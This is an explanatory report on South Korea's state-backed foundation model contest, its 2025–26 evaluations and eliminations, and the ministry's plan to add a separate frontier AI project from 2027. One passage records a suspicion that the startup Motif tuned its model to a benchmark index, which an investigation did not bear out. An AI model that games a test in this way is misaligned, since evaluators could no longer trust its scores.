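# South Korea's plan to split its homegrown AI programme into a frontier track and an industrial track from 2027

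## The foundation model project and the terms needed to follow its change

South Korea has run a state-backed contest to build its own large AI models since 2025. On 2 October 2026, Ryu Je-myung, second vice minister at the Ministry of Science and ICT, told reporters in Seoul that the effort would run on two tracks from 2027. One track is a new project to build a model close to the world's best, with about 4.7 trillion won of proposed state investment, and the other is a separate effort to use Korean models in industry (Jie, *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*, 2026).

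The existing contest continues in the meantime and should produce two winners in February 2027. Its official name is the independent AI foundation model project, which Koreans shorten to Dokpamo. Nam's *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026) reports a ministry statement that the frontier project is a new initiative and does not replace the old one. Still, the old project had until then aimed both to catch up with the world's best models and to spread Korean AI through the economy.

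The ministry writes the contest's rules, hands out the resources and picks the winners. Its head, Bae Kyung-hoon, is also a deputy prime minister. Bae marked a first year in office in July 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*), so the contest had already opened when Bae arrived. Ryu, the vice minister, presents most of the decisions relevant here. Three teams remain after the August 2026 cut (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*): LG AI Research, the AI laboratory of the LG industrial group; SK Telecom, a mobile operator; and Upstage, a startup. Each leads a consortium of other companies and universities.

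### Models, chips and data

A foundation model is a large AI system trained on broad data that can do many different jobs, roughly as Lokmat Times defined it in *S. Korean tech consortiums launch projects for homegrown AI models* (2025). The same model can translate a contract, answer a customer's question or write code. A hospital or a shipyard can adapt it to its own work instead of starting from nothing, which is why governments see it as something like infrastructure.

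The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. ETRI, a state-funded research institute that joined one of the original five teams, said its own model has 100 billion of them.

Training sets those numbers. The model receives a fragment of text and predicts what comes next, and a procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly less wrong. Repeating this over trillions of words produces most of what the model can do. Further training on selected examples and on tasks with checkable answers makes it useful as an assistant. For a large model, all this takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, and the developer pays for it before the model has any users.

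Once a model is trained, its parameters stay fixed and each answer costs little, but every question adds to the cost, so the total grows with the number of users. A programme to build a leading model needs a great deal of computing power at once, while a programme to spread existing models through factories and government offices needs a steady supply year after year.

The chips are GPUs, which do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The number of GPUs a team has, and how long it has them, limits how large a model it can train and on how much data. A team with few GPUs can train a smaller model, or it can take longer and fall behind its rivals.

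But extra chips are of limited use without good data. The model learns only from the text, code, images and sound that its developer can collect, and much of the best material is under copyright or held by companies and public bodies. So three days after opening the contest in June 2025, the ministry invited organisations that hold data to offer it for training, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Collecting Training Data for Domestic AI*.

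### Frontier, open-weight and sovereign

A frontier model is one of the most capable in the world at a given date. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, quotes Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI and data policy at Gachon University, as saying that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different."

Most users do not need a frontier model for most jobs. In a Facebook post that Nam quoted in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026), Bae argued that industry needs AI suited to each field in cost, speed, security and specialisation, which need not be a massive frontier model.

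An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer publishes, so that anyone with enough hardware can download, run and adapt it. Users can reach a closed model only through the developer's own service, and the developer can raise the price or cut them off. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source in the full sense, because the developer may keep the training data and methods private.

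LG's K-EXAONE is a Korean open-weight model. In January 2026 it ranked seventh in the world among such models on an index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to The Korea Times (2026), and the other nine in the top ten were all Chinese or American. Seventh is respectable, but the ranking leaves out the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a model can rank high on it and still be some way from the frontier.

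Sovereign AI means AI that a country can build, run and control without depending on foreign suppliers, but there is no agreement on how much independence that requires. A strict reading would rule out every Korean model, since the teams train on chips from the American company Nvidia. The government has never been that strict. The joint ministry document *‘국가 AI역량 강화방안’ 후속조치* (관계부처 합동, April 2025) aimed for Korean-made AI chips to make up as much as half of a planned national computing centre by 2030.

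The ministry accepted foreign hardware but was stricter about the models themselves. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud, one of the country's best-known developers, for failing the project's sovereignty requirement. According to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the dispute concerned the origin of the weights in the encoder, a component that converts material such as images into a form the rest of the model can use.

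### Why the government wanted Korean models

The idea predates both the contest and the present government. On 20 February 2025 the ministry, then under Yoo Sang-im, presented the National AI Committee with a plan for national AI capacity, 국가인공지능위원회's *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025). According to the plan, Korea had far too little computing power to develop high-performance models, and its own models were still more than a year behind those of the United States.

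DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just surprised the industry with a strong model that it said had cost little to train. The ministry also argued that this new phase of competition gave Korea a chance if the state supplied money and policy support. The plan proposed more computing infrastructure, a world-class model, more skilled researchers and a set of leading projects to bring AI into the economy.

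When the contest opened in June, under a new administration, officials put more weight on the risk of depending on foreign AI. Song Sanghoon, a director general at the ministry, said the project aimed to secure Korea's "technological sovereignty" as well as to produce a model. By the time the teams were selected in August, the stated aims were global competitiveness and "digital sovereignty", according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). The concern is presumably that if hospitals, tax offices and factories all run on a foreign company's model, that company or its government can change the terms.

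*What Is Sovereign AI?*, a blog post by the Korean software firm Hancom, says the government saw risks to security, the economy and control over data in public services. This account is second-hand, and Hancom has an interest in the matter. The risk looked less hypothetical by June 2026, when The Asia Business Daily's *'Sovereign AI' Gains Momentum Amid U.S. Export Controls* reported that Washington had restricted the export of Anthropic's model Mythos.

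Economic growth was another motive. In a slide presentation, Kim (2025), who directs AI policy research at the state's National Information Society Agency, presented AI as a remedy for low growth, falling birth rates and an ageing population. A shrinking workforce has to produce more per worker, and on this view AI will make that possible.

On 8 September 2025 a new presidential-level committee adopted the goal of making Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. In practice this means coming third, because the United States and China are so far ahead. The action plan that followed, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), divided the work into twelve areas, including AI models, industry, public services and defence.

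These motives do not all require the same kind of model. A country worried about being cut off needs a domestic model good enough to fall back on, while a manufacturer wants one that is cheap, reliable and trained on its own processes. Only the claim to world rank and some of the security work clearly require a model close to the world's best. The 2025 project pursued all of these aims through one competition with one headline target.

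### The rules of June 2025

The ministry and three of its agencies opened applications on 20 June 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works* gives the fullest account of the terms in English. The ministry would choose up to five teams of mainly Korean companies and institutions, and every team had to include university students so that the project would also train people. According to MLex's *South Korea to pick teams soon to develop powerful national AI model* (2025), only domestic organisations were eligible, and fifteen consortia applied.

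Five teams would start, and an evaluation every six months would reduce their number. The original schedule, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs*, went from five teams to four, then three, then two in 2027. Each evaluation would combine contests judged by experts and the public, benchmark tests (standard sets of questions with known answers), checks on Korean-language ability and safety, and a count of the derivative models that other developers had built on the team's work. Counting derivative models rewards a model for being useful to other developers, which a very large and powerful model may not be.

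State support came mostly in kind:

- Each team would begin with 500 GPUs and could rise to more than 1,000 if it did well. The ministry set aside 157.6 billion won to lease chips from private owners until mid-2026, after which the teams would draw on 10,000 that the government was buying.
- For data, each team could receive up to 10 billion won a year towards joint purchases of copyrighted material, and another 3 to 5 billion won to build and process its own.
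- A team that recruited outstanding researchers from abroad could get up to 2 billion won a year in matching funds. This support would run through 2027 even for teams that had lost.

In return, the ministry wanted the models to be largely open source, and the share each company had to contribute depended partly on how open it was willing to be. Applicants also had to say how they would benefit the country, for instance by widening public access to AI or helping public services and industry adopt it, and the judges considered these plans. The industrial track planned for 2027 therefore builds on an aim that was already in the original call.

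The prize for the last two teams was 1,000 GPUs each throughout 2027. Korea had too few chips to keep spreading them across teams for long, so the competition was meant to determine where to concentrate them. Ryu defended the design on those grounds in October 2026 but conceded that it had stigmatised the eliminated companies.

### The 95 percent target

The main goal was to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of global AI models released within the previous six months. The ministry's English announcement of 27 June 2025, which ACerS Bulletin's *AI with national nuances* quotes, put it more loosely as "≥95% performance against leading global models". The six-month window in the Korean call matters because the standard changes as new models are released.

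Suppose that the world's best model scores 60 on some test when the contest begins, and a Korean team builds one that scores 57. It has hit the target exactly. Now suppose the team stops there while the leader gains 15 points every six months. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Leader's score | Korean model's score | Korean score as share of leader's | Score needed for 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
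| Start | 60 | 57 | 95% | 57 |
| After six months | 75 | 57 | 76% | 71.25 |
| After a year | 90 | 57 | 63% | 85.5 |

The Korean model has not become worse, but to keep its 95 percent, the team would have had to gain more than 14 points every half-year, nearly as many as the leader, with whatever chips and data it had. Training a large model also takes months, so a team has to commit to a design before it knows which rival will set the standard on evaluation day.

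The goal looked plausible in 2025. In a chart of test scores from Kim's slides, Grok 4, the top model shown, scored 73 and LG's EXAONE 4.0 scored 64. EXAONE had 88 percent of Grok 4's score and needed a little over five more points to meet the goal. Anyone who assumed the top score would stay the same could reasonably think that another year and a few hundred more GPUs would close the gap.

A percentage of a test score is also an unreliable measure of ability. If a test is easy enough for the leader to score 98 out of 100, a model that scores 94 passes the 95 percent mark, but the same two models might score 60 and 30 on a harder test. The result therefore depends heavily on who picks the tests. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Presents Work Plan to Presidential Office* reported that by December 2025 the ministry was also using world rank, with the goal of a top-ten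 model by the second half of 2026. Rank can't replace the ratio, because a model can be tenth in the world and still be far behind the first.

The evaluations compared the Korean teams with one another, and the plan called for two of them to remain at the end. Two teams could therefore win everything on offer without reaching 95 percent, even if the gap between them and the frontier grew.

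## The competition among Korean AI teams, 2025 to August 2026

The ministry cut the fifteen applicants to ten after reviewing their written applications, and then to five after presentations, according to Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*. On 4 August 2025 it named Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, LG AI Research and NC AI, the AI arm of a games company. The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* lists the losing finalists as the internet company Kakao, the telecoms operator KT, Konan Technology, the science university KAIST and a startup called Motif Technologies.

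Naver Cloud lost its place in the project in January 2026. Motif failed to win a place in August 2025, won one in February 2026 and lost it that August. Kakao never got in, although Nam lists it with Naver and Motif as developers that the project eliminated.

The five teams were to share about 200 billion won in support. The Korea Times reported that all of them asked for data, and the ministry set aside 10 billion won for joint purchases and 20 billion won for broadcast video. Each team also got 2.8 billion won to build its own datasets, slightly less than the minimum in the original call. Only Upstage asked for help hiring researchers from abroad.

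Upstage, NC AI and LG AI Research could each have 512 Nvidia B200 GPUs or 1,024 of the older H100s. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud were also competing but got none at first, because both had won the contract to rent GPUs to the project. They would become eligible in the second half of 2026.

### The first evaluation, January 2026

The ministry announced the first results on 15 January 2026. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, a panel of ten outside experts for 35, and a group of 49 specialist users, including heads of AI startups, for 25. The experts read each team's technical report and the log files from its training runs. The users tried websites that ran on the models and considered the models' operating costs.

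LG AI Research came first or tied for first in every part. The scores DigitalToday published for LG add up to 90.2, including a perfect 25 from users. The ministry did not publish totals for the other teams.

Ten points of the benchmark score depended on five tests that compared each model with a foreign model the team had set as its target, so a team could get full marks without being near the frontier. LG and Upstage both got all ten points. According to Inven Global's transcript of the briefing, Ryu said that some teams had matched or beaten their targets but that a gap to the very best models remained.

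The ministry had planned to drop one team but dropped two. NC AI missed the benchmark threshold. Naver Cloud's scores were high enough to advance, but the ministry ruled that its model was not independent.

### How much foreign work a Korean model may contain

The project notice defined an independent model as one developed in Korea from design through pre-training, the long first phase of training on raw data. A foreign model with some extra Korean training did not count. The evaluators turned this into three tests:

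- On the technical side, a team could use open-source designs, but it had to initialise the weights, meaning start them from fresh values, and do the training itself.
- The policy test was whether the team could keep developing and running the model without anyone abroad being able to restrict it through a licence or other control.
- The ethical test covered licence terms and proper credit for borrowed work.

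The first test matters because a developer who copies an architecture still has to pay for training, while one who copies the weights benefits from someone else's training.

Naver's trouble came from its own technical report for a HyperCLOVA X Seed model, where it wrote that it had taken the weights for its video and audio encoders from an existing open model. Ryu said that using an outside encoder was normal practice, but that Naver had kept the weights frozen, so its own training never changed them. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small. By then the evaluation was over, and the ministry did not consider the explanation.

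Critics also accused Upstage and SK Telecom of failing to credit work they had drawn on. The experts considered this an ethical shortcoming, not a technical defect, and the ministry allowed both teams to advance.

The ruling on Naver is defensible, since the company had said in writing that it used someone else's weights. But the notice referred to whole models derived from foreign ones, and it was unclear how that applied to one component. The ministry more or less admitted this when it promised more specific standards for the next round, with marks based on how much of the training a team had done. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) described the same plan.

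Even the strict rule allows extensive use of foreign work. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an attention mechanism adopted from the Chinese company DeepSeek, English web text mainly from a dataset Nvidia published, and artificial training data generated partly with "stronger open-source models". Upstage adapted a method for handling long texts from Kimi, a Chinese model family. None of this breaks the rule, because the Korean teams trained the weights, so "independent" describes who did the training more than where the ideas and data came from.

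Upstage's second model was another test of the rule. According to its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company copied 2.3 percent of the weights from its previous model and started the rest from random values. In a trial on a slightly smaller model, this cut the data needed to reach a given level of training error by about 40 percent. A rule that all weights must start afresh would forbid this if read literally, but Upstage was reusing its own weights, not a foreign developer's. The ministry checked independence again in the second round and eliminated no team on those grounds.

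### The vacant place

After eliminating two teams, the ministry opened a call for a fourth team. Anyone could apply, including the two eliminated teams. Three days after the January result, Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) reported that Naver Cloud, Kakao and NC AI were staying out. Many in the industry thought the benefits were too small to justify the risk, presumably of losing publicly a second time.

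Two startups, Motif and Trillion Labs, applied to the additional call, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Motif And Trillion Labs Apply For Additional Call For 'National AI' Project*. The ministry chose Motif in February and gave it the use of 768 B200 GPUs, along with data support on the same terms as the other teams. Motif had from February to July to build its model, while the other three teams had from January to June. The ministry evaluated all four together in August.

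### The models of summer 2026

All four second-round models are mixtures of experts, which contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 256 experts in most of its layers and uses eight at a time, so each token is processed by about 33 billion of the model's 688 billion parameters. The whole model still has to fit in memory, but it needs far less computation per answer than a model of the same size that uses all its parameters for every token.

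The scores below from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index are reported in *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han and Kim, 2026). The index combines tests of coding, scientific reasoning, general ability and agentic work, in which the model uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

| Team | First-round model (parameters) | Second-round model (parameters) | Parameters used per token | Index score, August 2026 |
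|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE (236 billion) | K-EXAONE 2.0 (750 billion) | 37 billion | 31 |
| SK Telecom | A.X K1 (519 billion) | A.X K2 (688 billion) | 33 billion | 35 |
| Upstage | Solar Open (102 billion) | Solar Open 2 (250 billion) | 15 billion | 37 |
| Motif | none | Motif 3 (314 billion) | 13 billion | 47 |

The two largest models got the two lowest scores. LG more than tripled the size of its model, but the new model improved little on several of the tests reported in LG AI Research's *K EXAONE 2.0 750B A37B*, the page that accompanies the download. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the new model scored 83.5 and the old one 83.8. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, LG's score rose from 13.6 to 18.3, but DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 37.7. LG said in August that it had used the round to lay the groundwork for flagship-scale models and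 to solve the engineering problems of training and running them. That work may well help LG later.

SK Telecom improved much more. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8.3 to 27.8, and on one set of competition mathematics problems A.X K2 scored 97.1, the best of the eight models in the company's comparison. It did much worse on some agent tasks. On Terminal Bench, which tests work through a computer's command line, A.X K2 scored 36.0 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 65.9. SK Telecom said it had done only limited training for such work.

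Computing power limited how much data SK Telecom could train on. The company planned its training around 512 B200 GPUs for about 70 days, or some 860,000 GPU-hours. It had collected roughly 16.2 trillion tokens of candidate data, far more than it could use in that time, and pre-trained the model on about 8.2 trillion. It therefore chose its data more carefully, and got a better model from fewer tokens than in the first round. It said more data would have improved the model further.

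Upstage built Solar Open 2 for long tasks. In standard attention, a model compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Solar Open 2 uses standard attention in only 12 of its 48 layers. The other 36 keep a running summary of fixed size, which lets the model handle about a million tokens at once. Upstage also has a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) designed for Korean. The company found that foreign tokenizers need 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens for the same Korean text, which gives Upstage an advantage when customers pay by the token.

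Motif designed more of its architecture itself. *Motif 3* (2026) describes an attention mechanism that computes two patterns, one meant to capture relevant context and the other noise, and subtracts the second from the first. In trials with models of about 10 billion parameters, the mechanism reached the same training error as DeepSeek's method with 9.2 percent less data. The mechanism still uses DeepSeek's technique for saving memory. Motif then trained seven specialist versions of the model and used them to teach a single general one.

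The teams were also fairly open with their work. LG and SK Telecom put their models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, and LG switched to a licence that allows unrestricted commercial use. Motif had promised to publish its weights, code and optimisation software.

### Motif's elimination, August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the ministry announced that Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research would advance. This eliminated Motif, the team with the best score on the international index.

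The points were still split 40, 35 and 25, but much of what made up those scores had changed. The Artificial Analysis index replaced the earlier global benchmarks, including the comparison with targets that teams had set themselves. The rest of the benchmark score came from National Information Society Agency (NIA) tests of Korean, mathematics, safety and other areas. The ministry also added ordinary users to the evaluation. It drew 200 at random from about 1,400 volunteers, and 185 took part. Ryu later cited the addition of users as an example of adapting the rules to a moving target, in ZDNet Korea's *독파모 끝까지 간다* (2026).

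Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) and other reports include the ministry's figures for the top score and the average in most categories. Han and Kim obtained Motif's full breakdown. The average total in the table is the sum of the category averages.

| Category | Maximum | Top score | Average of four teams | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
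| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 11.9 (Motif) | 9.5 | 11.9 |
| NIA tests | 15 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| Expert panel | 35 | 29.5 (LG) | 28.8 | 27.1 |
| Specialist users | 15 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) | not published | 8.4 |
| Ordinary users | 10 | 7.6 (LG) | not published | 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | not published | 68.9 | 65.8 |

Motif finished about four points below the average of the three teams that survived. Han and Kim point out that Motif's lead over LG on the index shrank from 16 points out of 100 to 4 when the ministry converted it to a 25-point scale. The same would happen to a lead on any test worth a quarter of the marks.

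The spread of scores in each category mattered more than the category's official weight, because a category in which all teams score about the same has little effect on the ranking. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026) gives the gap between first and last place as 4.0 points on benchmarks, 2.4 with the experts and 5.0 with users. User scores therefore separated the teams more than benchmarks did, although they were worth only 25 points and benchmarks were worth 40. The figures also imply that LG, which had swept the first round, came last on benchmarks in the second and made up for it in the other categories.

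The ministry was not entirely consistent about why it rejected Motif. Ryu called Motif's technology world-class and said the model had lost on usability and practical application. Two days later a senior official told Edaily reporter Kim Hyun-ah that practicality was not the only reason and that Motif had scored low on both expertise and usability, according to Kim's *Ministry of Science and ICT Reveals Reasons for Motif's Rejection* (2026). The scores fit the official's account, because Motif also came last with the expert panel. But only 10 of the panel's 35 points were for strategy and technology, while 15 were for effects on the wider AI ecosystem and global impact, so a low score did not necessarily mean that the experts thought poorly of the model.

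Some people had also suspected Motif of tuning its model to the index. Ryu said that the ministry had asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and that the firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation or of fitting the model to the test. According to Kim's *Reason for AAII No. 1 Motif's Elimination* (2026), the matter did not affect the result.

The project aimed to find both a model that government offices and factories could soon use and the team most likely to approach the world's best, and its scoring favoured the first aim. The result is easier to defend on that aim, because it made sense to ask users and to reward a team for having partners, and Motif had only about 30 employees. The scoring looks like a strange way to pursue the second aim.

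### The objection and the stigma

At first the ministry would not release even the top scores. It argued that publishing them in January had given the winner more credit than its marks deserved and risked stigmatising the other teams. After two days of criticism it released the top scores, but not the totals or the overall ranking.

Motif had said it would not contest the decision. By 27 August, however, it had filed a formal objection asking the ministry to disclose the results and review them again, according to Financial News' *Motif, despite ranking first in AAII, was eliminated* (2026). The ministry dismissed the objection in September and would explain its specific reasons later, according to a ZDNet Korea headline of 11 September. Motif may have had a weak case on the marks, but its complaint was largely about transparency, so dismissing it before giving specific reasons was a poor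 response.

Bae was not satisfied with the evaluation either. Nam reported in September that the minister had described the system in August as "lagging behind global standards". The criticism was awkward because the minister's own staff had designed the system and had just used it to remove a company.

In October, Vice Minister Ryu conceded that elimination had stigmatised the losing teams and said the ministry had seen the risk from the start, Nam reported.

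The stigma hurt the project as well as the losing teams. A company that sells AI to banks and government offices has a lot to lose if the state announces that its model is not good enough, or not really Korean. For a firm the size of Naver or Kakao, a few months with several hundred GPUs may not be worth that risk. By February 2026 the ministry was choosing its fourth national team from two startups, one of which, fortunately, was Motif.

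### What the competition produced

Within about a year, the ministry's funding had produced several large Korean models. Ryu said in August that seven of the roughly 58 companies with models on the Artificial Analysis index were Korean, and that only twelve countries were represented. LG's first-round model scored 32 on the index in January, according to the Asia Business Daily's *LG Unveils Proprietary AI Foundation Model "K-ExaOne," Ranks 7th Globally*, and Motif's scored 47 in August. If the index remained comparable over those months, that is a large gain.

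It is hard to say how much of the teams' progress was due to the competition. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage were already building models before it began and would surely have continued. The deadlines and free chips probably led them to build larger models sooner. The case for the project is strongest with Motif, a small company that would have found it harder than LG to rent 768 B200 chips for half a year.

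An industry official told Nam that the project had enlarged the pool of skilled people and that companies had committed significant resources of their own. Neither claim came with a figure, though the first is plausible because every team had to include students and train a large model to a deadline. The ministry expected to spend about 120 billion won on leasing chips for the three remaining teams in the next round, on top of the original 200 billion won.

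Even Motif's score of 47 was well short of the 57 or more that the ministry estimated a model needed to meet the 95 percent target that month. The three teams still in the competition had scored between 31 and 37.

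## Why the ministry separated the frontier goal, April to September 2026

The ministry had been rethinking the project since April 2026, and Bae described a two-track strategy to reporters in July, a month before the evaluation results. Motif's elimination therefore did not cause the change of plan.

### Claude Mythos Preview

When reporters asked in October why the ministry was overhauling the project, Ryu pointed to one American model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to the interview in ZDNet Korea. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the model's abilities "could reshape cybersecurity", and it set up Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software before such abilities spread. It named eleven partners at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, none of them Korean.

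Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to the announcement that *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) discusses. Attackers can use these flaws to break into systems. Software makers need time to repair each one, and users need time to install the repair, so whoever has such a model first can get a head start on everyone else who runs the same software.

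Willison described Mythos as a general-purpose model, like Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. This was awkward for Korea because, if skill at finding flaws comes with general ability, a country whose models are behind the frontier is also behind in cyber defence, however good its security companies are.

In May the security chiefs of Korea's three mobile operators formed their first joint council and discussed the "Mythos shock" along with the previous year's hacking incidents (정, 2026, *통신3사 CISO협의체 첫 가동*). The alarm grew in June, when Anthropic cut off foreign access to its top model. Financial News reported that Korean security firms were worried about defences that depended on foreign software, and that the government had begun to consider building its own security model, a "Korean Mythos".

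The cut-off strengthened the case for a Korean frontier model, but it cannot have started the review, which was nearly over by then. Ryu mainly cited scale. He said the firms and experts the ministry consulted agreed that AI competition had moved to a different level after Mythos, and the ministry concluded that a project the size of the existing one was too small a response.

### From the consultations to the September budget

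The consultations ran from April to mid-June. The ministry asked whether it could close the gap by keeping the knockout format and handing out more GPUs, according to Ryu's answers in 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. The common answer was that Korea had to concentrate its resources instead of dividing them.

Ryu did not name the firms or experts. AI companies will nearly always tell a ministry to spend more on AI, so their agreement about scale is weak evidence. Their agreement about concentration is stronger evidence, because most of them would presumably lose from it.

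The ministry also seems to have requested money before it had finished consulting. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, said in October that the ministry had sent a draft budget to the fiscal authorities on 29 May, according to 서 (2026), *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. Bae did not dispute the date. Korean ministries have to file their budget requests by the end of May, so the ministry may have sent the draft then to avoid waiting another year. The draft is not public, so it is unclear how much of the eventual plan was in it.

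Bae said at the National Assembly's audit on 6 October that he had proposed the frontier project himself and had discussed it with the presidential office and the fiscal authorities, as 서 (2026) reported in *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*.

The press published the first figures at the start of July, reporting that the government would use unexpectedly high tax revenue from the chip industry to put 5 trillion won into a Korean model and secure 10,000 GPUs. The ministry replied that the government had not decided anything, but agreed that competing at the frontier would require focused support, according to 이데일리's *과기부 "5조원·GPU 1만개는 너무 앞선 얘기"* (2026).

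On 16 July the ministry presented its plans for the rest of the year to the president. They included a Korean model ranked around the world's top ten by the end of 2026 (박, 2026, *과기정통부, 글로벌 최상위 '독자 AI 모델' 승부수*). Four days later Bae told a press conference that the government would develop a frontier model alongside the existing foundation model project, and that this would take about 3.5 trillion won or more. He explained that the existing project had been for public services and industry, while the new one would make Korea competitive at the highest world level (헤럴드경제 미주판, 2026, *배경훈 부총리, "프론티어 AI 추진, 3조5000억원 대규모 투자 필요"*).

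The old project's headline target was the 95 percent mark, and its call listed public services and industry lower down. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told Lee of The Korea Times that the project's original purpose "was actually to develop a frontier model at the time". Bae had in effect moved the harder half of the project into a new one, and Bae's claim that the old project had always been for the easier work is a generous reading of its history.

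The cabinet approved the 2027 budget proposal on 1 September. It gave the ministry about 5.6 trillion won for top-level AI models and technology, including 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs in the class of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin, according to 서 (2026), *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*. These were more or less the same sums that the ministry had called premature in July.

The government still had not settled how to spend the funds. It was considering how to link the new project to the old one. Critics said the old project took too long to reach a final choice and spread chips too thinly in its early rounds. 이데일리's *5조 프론티어 AI, 독파모 다음은?* (2026) reported that the way to run the frontier project was still described as undecided on 8 September, at an event for the first anniversary of the presidential AI strategy committee.

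### Late September

LG, SK Telecom and Upstage had meanwhile started on their third-round models. On 28 September Herald Business reported that the ministry might overhaul the project and that officials were discussing a special purpose company for frontier development. Other outlets wrote that the review also covered the third evaluation, so the government might not finish the contest for which the three companies were training large models.

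The ministry's replies did not quite match. On 29 September, a ministry official said the three teams would go on to the next evaluation as planned (김, 2026, *"독파모 중단 없다"…과기정통부, 3차 평가 예정대로 추진*). But Nam also obtained a ministry statement that "no decision has been made" on whether to end the project.

Bae settled the matter on Facebook that night, writing that the project would continue and that Korea should pursue frontier AI at the same time. The post, as quoted in iNews24's *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다"* (2026), argued that many industries do not need a massive model. It also acknowledged the old project's limits, noting that many Korean workplaces were using Chinese open-weight models. Bae wrote that the next goal should be AI that people in the field choose, which a few more benchmark points would not achieve. Now that GPUs were less scarce, Bae added, the ministry should focus less on which developers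 to eliminate and more on helping more of them grow.

This is a sensible response to what had happened to Naver and Motif, but it is almost the opposite of what Ryu said the firms and experts had recommended. Bae wanted to spread chips to more companies, including startups, while the firms and experts wanted the state to concentrate them. The government could do both only through separate programmes, and by the end of September the two-track plan had become a way to do that.

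### The plan to use the two finalists

Bae told lawmakers on 23 October that the ministry's original idea was to let the third evaluation in the old contest choose two winners, as planned, and then have those two develop the frontier model. The ministry would not have needed a second selection.

The number of GPUs involved ruled this out. Each company in the existing project gets about 1,000, and Bae said the frontier project would provide 10,000 or more. He feared the ministry would face accusations of steering resources to particular companies.

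The companies that entered in 2025 did not think they were competing for anything close to the 4.7 trillion won that the government now proposes to invest. In August a ministry official put the cost of renting 1,000 GPUs for six months at about 40 billion won per team, as 안 (2026) reported in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*. At that rate, each of the two finalists could expect GPU rental worth about 80 billion won in 2027. Splitting the 4.7 trillion won between them would have given each 2.35 trillion, about 29 times as much. The comparison is rough, because rented chips go back to their owner and purchased ones last for years.

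Naver, Kakao and NC AI did not apply for the vacant place in January 2026, but they might well have done so if trillions of won had been at stake. If the ministry had multiplied the prize afterwards, they would have had a fair complaint. Motif would have had a stronger one, because it had competed and lost in August despite its index score.

So the ministry decided to choose the frontier developer through a new open call, which would give outsiders a chance, and to provide the money as an equity investment instead of a grant. The winner would have to give up a share of ownership in return, and the state-run Korea Development Bank would have to examine the deal before the money is paid.

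With both changes, one company or alliance will still receive 10,000 chips that its rivals do not have, and Park raised the favouritism objection against the revised plan as well. An open call can make the choice easier to defend, but only if the criteria suit the job.

Bae did not say when the ministry dropped the original idea. The two-track strategy he described in July fits either version, because the finalists could have done the frontier work while industry used their existing models.

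### Which reasons call for a second project

Bae and Ryu gave several other reasons for the new project, and some of them only show that the old one was too small.

Ryu said that 1,000 GPUs per company would not let Korea keep up with frontier models. This is very likely true, given how much a shortage of computing power had limited SK Telecom's training. More chips alone are not enough, as Motif's lead over LG on the index showed. But the ministry could have provided more chips without separating the frontier goal, by giving them to the existing finalists as it first intended.

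The case for concentrating resources would justify replacing the old format or cutting it short, but not running another programme beside it. If the firms and experts were right that Korea should not divide its resources, the natural conclusion is a single project with one or two developers. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, drew roughly that conclusion in The Korea Times, suggesting that the government might do better to concentrate on the frontier model. The two finalists' 2,000 GPUs are admittedly a small diversion next to 10,000 newer ones, but skilled researchers may be harder to share.

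National security is more complicated because it covers two worries. One is that a foreign supplier will cut Korea off. Anthropic now lets security teams apply for three tiers of access, but the company or the US government could withdraw that access. A domestic model would reduce this risk even if it were somewhat behind foreign ones, and building one was already the goal of the first project.

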